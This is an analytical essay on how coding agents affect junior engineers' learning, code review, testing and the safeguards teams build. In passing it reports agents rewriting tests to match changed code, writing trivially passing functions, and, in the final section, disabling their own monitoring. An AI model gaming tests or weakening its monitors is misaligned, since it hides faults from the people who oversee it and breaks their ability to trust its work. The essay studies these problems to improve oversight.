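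Some of the questions tested memory, such as which functions the program contained, and an engineer at work can look that up. The agent users did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not on the kind that asked how the website would behave if a piece of code changed. That is arguably what an engineer most needs to know before editing the code. The students also didn't know they would be tested, whereas an engineer knows she may be called at the weekend to fix a fault. But a warning may not be enough, because Shen and Tamkin's participants knew a quiz was coming and those with AI still learned less.

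The students recognised that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it. That preference is sensible for a game that nobody will maintain but more worrying for a payment form.

The evidence from experienced developers is more limited. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten of them add features to an unfamiliar program with GitHub Copilot's agent. For eight, the test results were consistent with the quality of their explanations. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well. The study had no group working without an agent, so it can't show that the agent caused the mismatch, but it does show that a team can't infer from passing tests that the person who submitted a change understands it.

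### The practice that juniors may lose

Companies have traditionally trained engineers by giving them small pieces of real work. The spending limit would suit someone in their first year, because it takes about twenty lines of code and includes a hard-to-spot problem with simultaneous payments, and a colleague will review it. If a junior engineer gives the task to an agent, the company still gets its spending limit, but the engineer may not learn about the problem with simultaneous payments.

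In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied how junior engineers work with agents. They first asked five senior engineers for situations that call for experienced judgement, and the seniors settled on a web application that freezes without showing an error. Ten juniors, each with no more than a year's experience, then had 30 minutes to find its three bugs using Cursor. Five other seniors read the juniors' code and their prompts to the AI.

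Five juniors fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed one and one fixed none. One junior stopped after seven minutes with a bug still in the program. On a five-point scale, the juniors' average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 before the task to 3.3 afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and a hard task might have lowered their confidence as much without AI.

One junior let the agent fix all three bugs, then went back to ask how the fixes worked and took notes. This is close to the approach that produced the 86 percent in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Another was wary of using the agent in a language they didn't know well, so they asked it only about concepts and fixed none of the bugs. Explaining in an interview afterwards why they avoid agents, they said, "I might be faster this time but I might not be faster next time." But they thought they should have relied on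 the agent a bit more during the task. Protecting one's learning can take a lot of time, which a junior with a deadline may not have.

One senior described a "prompting spiral", in which a junior kept asking for another fix without reading the last one. Another said that juniors now report that something is broken without offering a theory of why. The seniors had developed their own judgement by reading a lot of code and causing failures; one had taken down a live database. A junior was uncomfortable submitting an agent's code: "It has my name on it, but I have no idea why it works."

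Senior engineers have probably always complained about junior ones, and one compared careless use of AI to copying answers from the website Stack Overflow. But someone who copied an answer usually still had to adapt it to their own program, whereas an agent does that for them.

Even companies that see the problem may leave the training to others, because a junior who does slowly what an agent could do quickly costs money now and may later take the resulting skill to a competitor. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) cites several economists who have modelled how automating entry-level tasks could cut juniors off from knowledge that people acquire only through practice, and early evidence that companies adopting AI have hired fewer juniors.

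Feng and colleagues propose that seniors review prompts along with code, and that juniors explain the important prompts. A senior would then see whether the junior had a theory about the bug or had just asked for another fix. Members of the same team acknowledge in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) that they don't know whether such reviews would sustain learning or turn into bureaucracy. The reviews would also add work for seniors, some of whom already have more code to review than they can manage.

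### Agents as teachers

Several engineers in the study by Feng and colleagues thought AI could help people learn. One senior thought it could let juniors "create messes faster" and learn from them. A junior said that finishing work sooner let them work on more things and so learn more. Others liked being able to ask basic questions without bothering a busy colleague. A junior who builds five payment features in the time one used to take could meet more problems, but how much they learn probably depends on whether they deal with those problems themselves or the agent does it for them.

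Fan summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised students' scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had the tutor. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127 percent and did no detectable harm in the exam. This is better evidence than Shen and Tamkin's six patterns that the way an AI helps affects learning, because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

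Using AI can also improve people's skills. In a trial with 211 participants by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan also describes, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains came mostly from people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant.

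A coding agent normally delivers the finished change, which makes it more like the first mathematics tutor than the second. Anthropic points out that Claude Code has modes designed for learning, but an engineer who uses them would have to accept working more slowly, possibly while her colleagues do not.

Supporters of agents can also object that these tests measure what people can do without AI, which may not matter for an engineer who, unlike a mathematics student in an exam, will usually have her agent. This is a good objection to quizzes about function names, but a weaker one when an engineer has to decide whether the agent is right. She can ask it whether two simultaneous payments could both get through, but she has to think of the question and recognise a bad answer. Neither Shen and Tamkin nor Balepur and colleagues tested how well people judge an agent's work while they can still use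 the agent, which is the skill that supervision needs most.

### How long the effects last

Fan separates what people produce with AI from the change in what they can do without it:

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

*K*₀ is a person's unaided ability before a period of using AI, and *K*₁ is their unaided ability afterwards, including what they retain over time and can apply to new problems. A company can easily count the features an engineer delivers, but it can't tell from that count whether Δ*K*, the change from *K*₀ to *K*₁, is positive or negative.

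The programming experiments found weaker understanding and less learning among students and among programmers new to a library, within about two hours of starting work. They didn't follow professional engineers for months, so they can't show whether people who stop writing code forget what they already knew, as Malouf fears. In one of the longer trials that Fan describes, 120 people studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or by traditional methods. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

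The longer-term evidence on programming is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests and practice, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested heavy reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly. This was not true of users linked to teams in two elite student contests, who seem to use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Those contests forbid AI, so people who let it replace their practice may never qualify. The records also can't rule out that people who were losing interest both relied more on AI and practised less seriously.

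Researchers have rarely tested flow itself in experiments. Shen and Tamkin came close by asking about enjoyment, which was high both with and without AI. A quarter of participants left comments. Those without AI called the task fun, while some with AI said they had felt lazy or wished they had paid more attention. AI users also found the task easier, but an easy task doesn't necessarily produce flow. The ParallelPilot experiment measured disruption to focus, but it compared two ways of running agents and didn't include anyone coding by hand.

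Yun and colleagues argue that researchers should ask both how well work with AI went and how it felt. Researchers could measure both by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI, as METR did, and asking developers at random moments how absorbed they were, as Csikszentmihalyi did with pagers. Recruitment would be hard. METR struggled to find developers who would do half of their work without AI even when it paid them, and those who most dislike agents might refuse to use them for the other half.

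## What repository records show about review and tests

GitHub keeps a dated record of every public pull request, including who opened it, who commented and whether anyone merged it. Researchers have used these records to examine whether review and automated tests still work as safeguards when agents write the code. The records don't rely on memory, as the surveys did, and they cover longer periods than the experiments, which lasted an hour or two. However, they include only the part of a reviewer's work that GitHub recorded.

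### How often people review agents' changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written in popular GitHub projects. For 20,621 of them, or 61 percent, they found no recorded review. The other 12,975 divide as follows:

| Who reviewed the change | Pull requests | Share of those reviewed | Share of all |
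|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 7,625 | 58.8% | 22.7% |
| People only | 1,316 | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Both | 4,034 | 31.1% | 12.0% |

The paper's text gives 40 percent for the changes that both reviewed, but 4,034 out of 12,975 is 31 percent. The last two rows together show that people visibly took part in reviewing 5,350 changes, or 16 percent of the total.

The same researchers also compared changes within the same projects and found that people took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of agents' changes and 30.8 percent of other people's. Many of these projects evidently reviewed little code in public, whoever wrote it. The reviewers' comments differed more. About 26 percent of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2 percent on people's changes.

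Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if nobody commented on it. A colleague who reads the spending-limit code for 40 minutes, concludes that two simultaneous payments can't both get through, and clicks "approve" without writing anything would not count as a reviewer. He would count as a human reviewer if he typed "LGTM" ("looks good to me") without opening the file. The total also includes changes that nobody merged, which did no harm by going unread.

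*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged changes, in 2,860 projects, until February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the roughly 14 percent for changes that people wrote. A minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed merges. In the median project, people reviewed nearly everything throughout the period.

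Projects also seem to choose which of an agent's changes to review. Among the agents' merged changes, 69 percent of those to tests had no human review, compared with 41 percent of refactoring and 25 percent of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the unreviewed share ranged only from 8 to 14 percent. These figures probably include the early months, so the current ones may be lower. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects skip what looks least risky. This is understandable, since a faulty test doesn't directly harm users, but the team will later rely on that test to decide whether other changes are safe.

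Whether an agent's change has been independently reviewed depends on whether the engineer who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer. The table gives averages across projects over the whole period, with small projects counting as much as large ones.

| Who reviewed a merged change | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
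| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

An independent human reviewed 65.5 percent of agents' changes, compared with 48 percent of people's, if the agent counts as the author and the engineer who submitted its work counts as a reviewer. The share for agents' changes drops to 25.4 percent if the engineer counts as the author and the agent as her tool. The second way of counting seems fairer for judging mandatory review. The engineer can notice where the agent departed from her instructions, but if she forgot about time zones when she wrote them, she will probably forget again when she checks the result.

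### Whether reviewers look as closely as before

More changes can get a review while each review becomes less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, using 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everyone.

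Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to approving agents' work and began checking it less carefully. They acknowledge that the agents may also have improved, which would lead equally careful reviewers to find fewer faults, write fewer comments and approve more changes. They argue that the drop in comments is too large for better code to explain, but comment counts don't measure how carefully reviewers read, and the time they spent reading isn't recorded. Reviews did arrive later, a median of 13.5 hours after a change was opened instead of 3.9, but the changes probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue.

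Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61 percent said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If they were still uncertain after reviewing, 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one. Respondents may have described how they think they should review. They may also have been more careful than the reviewers of 2025, since the two studies cover different people.

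*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes the longest comparison. It compares activity in the public repositories of AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects in early 2024, before agents were in use, and in the nine months to June 2026. In the later period, people reviewed about 80 percent of merged changes that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

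Human comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026 they were at 36 percent of their 2024 level for changes with traces of AI and 46 percent for the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Multiplying the two suggests, very roughly, that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before on almost three times as much code. One would expect this if reviewers had the same number of hours. But agents also tend to write wordy code, which may need fewer comments per line.

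The difference between the two groups supports only limited conclusions, because the "non-AI" group must contain a good deal of AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in only 17 percent of pull requests, although several leading developers report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. An engineer who has an agent write the code for the spending limit on her own machine and submits it under her own name may leave no trace of AI.

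Other records show slightly longer discussions when people review agents' code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations about specific pieces of code in 300 projects. Human reviewers' conversations had 11.8 percent more comments when the code was an agent's than when it was a person's, or about 1.97 comments per conversation compared with 1.76. Some of the extra comments came from agents wasting the reviewer's time. In one discussion, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one when the reviewer asked where it was. A longer conversation can therefore mean either a more careful reviewer or a less competent author.

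### How much one person can read

Reviewers may be perfectly willing to read everything and still run out of time. Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines a minute and that a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. Suppose an engineer runs five agents, and each spends only ten minutes of the day writing, at the lower speed. The rest of its time goes on searching, running tests and waiting for her. Together the agents produce

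5 agents × 10 minutes × 140 lines = 7,000 lines

At 40 lines a minute, she needs almost three hours to read them. At 20 lines a minute, she needs almost six.

If each agent writes for an hour, together they produce 42,000 lines. Agents rewrite much of their own code before they finish, so suppose that only a quarter of it remains. Reading those 10,500 lines once takes her four and a half to nine hours, and she still has to instruct the agents and look into anything she didn't understand.

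Reading speed also gives too low an estimate of review time. Google's records from before agents imply that reviewers spent an average of about 40 minutes on each change, though the median change altered only 24 lines, which take about a minute to read. A few very large changes probably pull up the average. Still, the reviewer of the spending limit has to find out what else uses the function that charges the card, which the twenty new lines don't show.

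The same calculation applies to whole changes. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. A practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues describes a reviewer spending 45 minutes on a change. At that rate, Chen's daily output would need 30 hours of review.

Many practitioners expect teams to react by reading less carefully. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to sort the claims in 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then combined the claims into a theory by hand. One writer said that an engineer with 200 AI-written changes to review in a few weeks is "skimming, not reading". Others argued that agents' polished code makes reviewers less careful, and that shallow reviews leave people less able to review the next change because they no longer know the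 code. The researchers present these claims as hypotheses. People who post about code review may be unusually annoyed by it, or may be selling a review tool.

### Agents as reviewers

Teams can use agents to fill the gap in review. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared how often projects merged agent-written pull requests after different kinds of review. The merge rate was 45.2 percent for those that only agents had reviewed (127 of 281) and 68.4 percent for those that only people had reviewed (804 of 1,176).

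The lower merge rate doesn't show that agents review badly, since a reviewer who is given ten faulty changes and correctly rejects them all has a merge rate of zero. The agents' comments may not even have caused the lower rate. People may choose to comment on changes they already want, while changes that interest nobody get only the automatic review and are then abandoned.

Merge rates also vary widely between tools. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports that maintainers of the Python projects studied merged 90 percent of the closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 38 percent of those from Devin, another coding agent. Codex may have written better code, or its users may have discarded more bad attempts before opening a pull request. If agent-only review was more common for tools with low merge rates, the gap that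 Chowdhury and colleagues found would appear even if the reviews made no difference.

Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge, either. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), current maintainers judged 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and would have merged only about 68 percent of them. The maintainers had less information than in a normal review, but the result shows how much a merge depends on who is deciding and when.

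Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that useless comments help explain the abandoned changes. In 60 percent of the 98 changes that only agents reviewed and nobody merged, fewer than about a third of the comments raised a serious problem. They didn't examine the comments on the merged changes, which may have been just as poor.

How often developers adopt suggestions is a more direct measure. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6 percent of the 88,011 code suggestions from agents and 56.5 percent of the 25,673 from human reviewers. That is about 14,600 adopted suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people, but somebody also had to consider or ignore about 73,000 other suggestions from agents. Adopted suggestions from agents also made the code longer and more complicated than those from people did.

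Over 95 percent of the agents' comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers made such comments too, but 31 percent of their comments on other people's code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. This fits the older finding that review spreads knowledge as well as catching mistakes. An agent reviewing the spending limit might find the wrong comparison sign, but its comment doesn't give a second person on the team a reason to learn how the limit works.

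Nearly all of these agents reviewed human-written code. Agents reviewed agent-written code in only 928 conversations, and in 94 percent of those, the same agent had written the code.

Different products may complement each other better. Osmani reports an engineer's trial of four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, of which 93.4 percent were flagged by only one reviewer and none by all four. Osmani takes this as a reason to run at least two different reviewers. But overlap would also be low if each tool raised its own false alarms, so a team would need to know how many of the 617 were real problems before paying for a second subscription.

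A better test of an AI reviewer starts from problems that are known to be real. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) does this for changes to the instruction files that agents follow. It ran three AI reviewers on 446 pull requests after two researchers had checked which of the human reviewers' concerns were valid. An AI review got credit only if it raised the same concern in the same direction. As the title indicates, the AI reviewers missed concerns that people had caught. This design can show what AI reviewers miss, but it gives them no credit for finding a real fault that every person overlooked. Instruction files also depend heavily on how a team likes to work, which any outside reviewer would find hard to judge.

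### When the same agent writes the code and the tests

A test supports a change only if it could have failed. Suppose the payment company already refuses any charge above 1,000 euros, and the agent tests the new daily limit with a payment of 2,000. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the agent wrote the limit. Running the test on the old code would show this.

In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), researchers took changes in which agents had tried to make a program faster and ran the accompanying tests on the old, slow code. In 17 of 28 merged changes, the tests still passed, so they couldn't show that the program had become faster. Some may have been there to check that it still gave the right answers, which is useful. The researchers then measured 30 merged changes themselves. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the study's standard, and nine brought no significant gain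 or made the program slower.

*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes a company that uses an agent to fix bugs in its own software. The engineers responsible for the code strongly preferred fixes with a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards. But only 39 percent of the company's human-written fixes for one common kind of bug in 2024 changed any tests.

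An agent can also alter existing tests. Osmani warns that agents sometimes change what a program does and then rewrite the test to match. In the payment example, an existing test checks that a payment bringing the total to exactly 500 euros succeeds. If the agent's code refuses that payment, the agent can either correct the code or edit the test to expect a refusal, and the tests will pass either way. Osmani therefore advises reviewers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. The projects that merged agents' test changes without human review skipped this check.

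Even when the agent didn't write the tests, code that passes them may not be good enough to merge. METR studied changes that five AI models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects with tests to check the solutions. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 of the AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR found that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, after adjusting for how often they rejected human-written changes.

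Some of these rejections were for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. In other cases, the maintainer thought the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor would. The proportion is probably lower for current agents, but changes that pass the tests can still be wrong because the tests don't check everything.

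That gap can stay hidden for some time. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) follows agents through a series of tasks on the same program. In one series, the agent had to make a module called CronTab work with Python 3, a newer version of the language. It fixed the parts the tests covered and passed the tests for that task and the next. On a later task, 8 of 10 tests failed because other parts of the module still used names that no longer existed. An agent that built on the human developers' earlier changes completed the same task. A reviewer who looked only at the test results would have approved the first change, and whoever worked on the later task would have had to find out why unrelated code was failing.

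Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI points out in writing about coding benchmarks, because the author of a pull request may write them to check one particular solution. A test for the spending limit might require the exact error message that the first engineer chose, and so reject an agent's correct version with a clearer message. METR found such cases in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked, but the problems came from a collection that people had already screened for overly strict tests.

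None of this establishes that agents' code causes more trouble than people's once a project has accepted it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people and checked which had introduced bugs. The agents' changes did as well or slightly better, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. This is the best evidence here that ordinary safeguards can still work. But maintainers had already rejected the worst changes, and people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks. The method also detects only bugs that somebody has found and fixed, and the data ended in November 2025, so a mistake like the one in CronTab might not have been found yet.

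### How companies may differ

Almost all of these records come from open-source projects, where maintainers often review work by strangers they may never hear from again. A company can require approval before merging, and a reviewer there can talk directly to the engineer who delegated the change. Colleagues also settle many questions in meetings or chat, so their pull requests may look less carefully reviewed than they were. But an engineer with a deadline may have only a few days to decide on a doubtful change, which an open-source maintainer could leave unmerged for a year.

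The data from Bodkin and colleagues come closest to independent company data, because the repositories they studied belong to AI developers and other large organisations. The 80 percent review rate in these repositories is far above what Duma and colleagues found in popular projects, although the two studies define review differently. The exception was 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of these accounts' changes in the full data, and about 40 percent in projects that were active throughout. Their rate had been about 50 percent in early 2024, so part of the gap with other accounts existed before agents did.

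Most figures from inside companies come from firms with something to sell. Osmani cites Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Faros tracked 22,000 developers and found that merges without any review rose by 31.3 percent as teams moved from low to high use of AI. This is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a rise from 2 to 2.6 percent of merges would matter far less than one from 40 to 52 percent.

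Faros also found that incidents per pull request more than tripled, which conflicts with the similar bug rates in the open-source comparison. This may be because companies give agents harder work, or because the teams that adopted AI fastest were under the most pressure to release. Anthropic, which sells an AI reviewer, says the tool raised the share of its own pull requests receiving a substantive review from 16 to 54 percent. The earlier figure implies that most changes at a leading AI company received only a cursory review before the tool was introduced. The later figure counts reviews by the agent, so it doesn't measure how many of those changes a person understood.

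## Case reports of teams that redesigned their safeguards

Some teams no longer expect ordinary code review to keep up with agents and have changed their safeguards. One team forbids people to read the code, while others limit agents to work a person can follow. Most of the evidence comes from the designers of these safeguards. Their accounts can show how the safeguards work, but seldom how often they fail.

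### A software factory in which nobody reads the code

In July 2025, three people at StrongDM, which sells security software, set out to see how far they could get without writing any code by hand. One of them, McCarthy, the company's co-founder and technology chief, describes the team's rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). The rules forbid humans to write or review code. People supply a specification and a set of scenarios, and agents write and test code until it satisfies both.

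The agents took shortcuts at first. A function that always returns "true" passes a narrow test that expects "true", and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to match its code. So the team turned to scenarios, which describe something a user does from start to finish. The team often keeps them outside the codebase, where the agents can't tailor the code to them. For the spending limit, one scenario might be that a customer who has already spent 450 euros makes two 40-euro payments at the same moment, one on the website and one in the app.

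An AI model judges the results, because much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI and may behave differently each time. The team then calculates what it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

A single figure like this can hide a serious fault. If the team observes 1,000 runs, and the 20 that involve simultaneous payments all let the customer overspend, satisfaction is still 98 percent. A payment company would have to check each scenario separately and accept no failures in some of them.

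The scenarios run against copies of Slack, Google Drive and other services that StrongDM's product connects to. Agents built these copies, which let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous in the real services. To reduce the risk that a copy contains the same misunderstanding as the code it tests, the team requires each copy to work with the software that outside developers already use to connect to the real service (Willison, 2026, *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*).

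The factory therefore replaces both peer review and ordinary tests. It also removes most of the interruptions, since nobody approves edits or answers an agent's questions. StrongDM says people define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and its constraints. An engineer might find that work absorbing, but any task she enjoys may be handed to a model next, because McCarthy wants engineers to keep asking "Why am I doing this?" on the assumption that a model should be doing it instead. He doesn't describe how the three felt about the work.

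Willison, an outside observer, visited in October 2025 with a small group of invited guests and saw working demonstrations of the copied services and of simulated users running through scenarios. The team has also published one program of about 32,000 lines, which anyone can inspect. Neither the demonstrations nor the published code shows how often the software fails for customers. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, or about $20,000 a month. Willison finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

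Accountability is harder to settle. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no human reviewed StrongDM's code, wrote the test that validated it or built the copy used for testing, whereas existing legal frameworks are based on the assumption that someone looked at the work. StrongDM can still accept responsibility for a failure, but it would have more trouble finding someone who could explain the decision that led to it.

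### Randomised tests in place of reading

Luu, a programmer who writes about measurement, is also comfortable releasing code that nobody has reviewed, because he has seen that approach work. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Luu, 2026) describes Centaur, the processor company where he spent the first decade of his career. Engineers there didn't review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock. About 80 percent generated new tests, and the rest repeated old ones. By Luu's account, Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. A group once read all the code as an experiment and found only a few bugs.

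The method is called randomised testing or fuzzing. For the spending limit, a program would make up thousands of sequences of payments, refunds and renewals. After each one it would check a rule that must always hold, such as that no customer spends more than 500 euros in a day. If each sequence has a probability *p* of exposing a fault, the chance that *n* independent sequences expose it at least once is

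1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Luu objects to ordinary continuous integration because it runs the same tests on every pull request. If a fault appears in one test sequence out of 10,000, running 1,000 different sequences gives about a 10 percent chance of finding it, and running 100,000 makes finding it almost certain. Running the same 1,000 sequences a hundred times would usually find nothing more than running them once.

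If the program never generates two payments at the same instant, *p* is zero for that fault, and no amount of computing will find it. The method can also fail because the rule is wrong, for example if it counts days by the server's clock.

Agents aren't yet good at avoiding these gaps. In June 2026 Luu found that fuzzers written by the best available models turned up real bugs within minutes in most projects, but missed basic cases that a person writing in a hurry would have included. He has tried having agents find and close the gaps themselves, but their work gets less useful over time unless he corrects them or they get outside feedback, such as customers' support tickets.

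Centaur's record is impressive, but it comes from the recollection of one former employee, Luu, who left in 2013, and people, not agents, wrote the code. The company also had about as many test engineers as designers, and Luu estimates that testing took 55 percent of their combined effort. At his current employer, people still review the bug fixes that his agents produce. Programmers who tried randomised testing on his advice found bugs at once, and two of these programmers found bugs in the major web browsers. This is good evidence that the method catches faults other checks miss, but not that a team can drop those checks. Boris Cherny, quoted by Willison in September 2026, says Anthropic runs daily fuzzing alongside many other guardrails, including ordinary tests and automated reviews. Cherny thinks production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by a person.

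### Letting agents write only what a person can follow

The opposite response is to slow the agents down, as Zechner (2026) argues in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*. Zechner created Pi, a framework for building agents, and Willison thinks this gives Zechner's opinion considerable credibility.

Zechner argues that a group of agents can add small errors, such as a duplicated function or a type that makes no sense, much faster than people do. When a codebase becomes painful to work in, somebody usually cleans it up, but an engineer who no longer works in the code doesn't notice how bad it has become. Each agent also sees only part of the codebase, so it misses code it could have reused and writes another version. As the codebase grows, an agent becomes less likely to find everything it needs to change. By the time the team notices the problem, its agents may be unable to fix it.

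McCarthy, by contrast, believes that long runs by agents began to "compound correctness rather than error" in late 2024. Whether errors build up may depend on what a team checks. Repeated attempts will probably get a permission right if StrongDM's scenarios test it, but duplicated code that nothing measures can pile up while every scenario succeeds. Luu, who likes the idea of software factories, agrees that whatever the tests leave unconstrained "will rapidly degrade". Zechner calls his evidence anecdotal, and it predates several better models, so errors may now build up more slowly than he feared.

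Zechner recommends that engineers limit the code agents generate each day to what they can properly review. If each change takes 40 minutes to review, as Google's older records suggest, an engineer willing to review for two hours a day could accept three changes. He also recommends that engineers write by hand whatever defines the system's overall shape, such as its architecture and the interfaces between its parts. Agents would get well-defined tasks on which nobody's life or income depends. This approach keeps peer review workable instead of replacing it, and leaves engineers some long stretches of difficult coding. The obstacle is competition. Orosz (2026), in *Ideas*, reports that developers are generating at least twice as much code as six months earlier. He considers slowing down a rational remedy but questions whether anyone is acting rationally.

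Yang's *Read Less, Steer More* offers a way to reduce the reading without reducing the output as much. Junior engineers Yang was coaching asked how to get better at reading code, because agents gave them so much of it. Yang's answer is to treat the agent as "a really fast typist". The engineer decides how the code should look, makes the agent justify anything that seems odd, and has it redo whatever differs from what she wanted. She then has less to puzzle out, for the same reason that people seldom struggle to read code they have just written. Yang suggests that beginners approve each edit separately for a while, and that anyone who needs to type code to work out where it belongs should do so.

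This approach is meant to ensure that engineers understand the changes they submit, which code reviewers used to take for granted. It also keeps the engineer's attention on one piece of work. Yang's evidence comes only from coaching, but it is consistent with the tic-tac-toe experiment, in which the few students who approved changes file by file understood their programs better than those who accepted changes automatically.

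### Stricter approval at Amazon

Amazon added human checks after an interruption in December 2025 to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers of AWS, its cloud business, what they are spending. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions and said the same problem could have occurred with any tool or none. Its new safeguards still included "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live system that customers use.

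Amazon's rule puts a second person at the point where a mistake can reach customers, whether an engineer or an agent made it. It also adds another interruption to that person's work. Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer, whether the rule covers access by agents, or whether there have been fewer failures since.

A second case, from Amazon's shopping site, is harder to interpret. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. In internal documents, Amazon announced "controlled friction" for changes to its most important systems, which number roughly 335 according to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*. Press reports added that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's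 approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, that no such requirement exists.

Amazon also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The documents and Amazon's denial are compatible if the extra friction applied to every change in those systems, however it was made. The case suggests that Amazon slowed down important changes after outages, but it is poor evidence that agents' code caused the outages.

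### Who is responsible for the checks

Thoughtworks and Martin Fowler brought senior engineers and executives together in Engelberg, Switzerland, in June 2026. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports that participants most often observed that agents produce code far faster than any organisation can establish whether to trust it. Several participants noted that nobody in the room could cite data on how many defects manual review catches. Review may still catch many, but a team that keeps it mandatory mainly to find defects is relying on a benefit it hasn't measured.

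Participants preferred checks that need few resources to run and are easy for a person to read, such as a test with a single input and a single expected output. One team combined fixed rules with three AI judges, and the share of changes accepted for merging on the first attempt rose from roughly 60 to 80 percent. Fewer changes needed rework, but the accepted changes weren't necessarily sound.

Participants didn't agree on who should own the tests, instructions and limits that surround an agent. Without an owner, these go out of date like any neglected code. A dedicated team could maintain them, but some participants feared a return to the days when developers handed their software to a separate operations team. The best-performing teams let agents propose changes to these safeguards after a failure and have a person prune the result.

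In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent that misreads its instructions may disable the check that would have revealed the mistake. Engineers therefore need to keep some checks, and the alarm that shows whether those checks are running, where agents have no permission to edit them.

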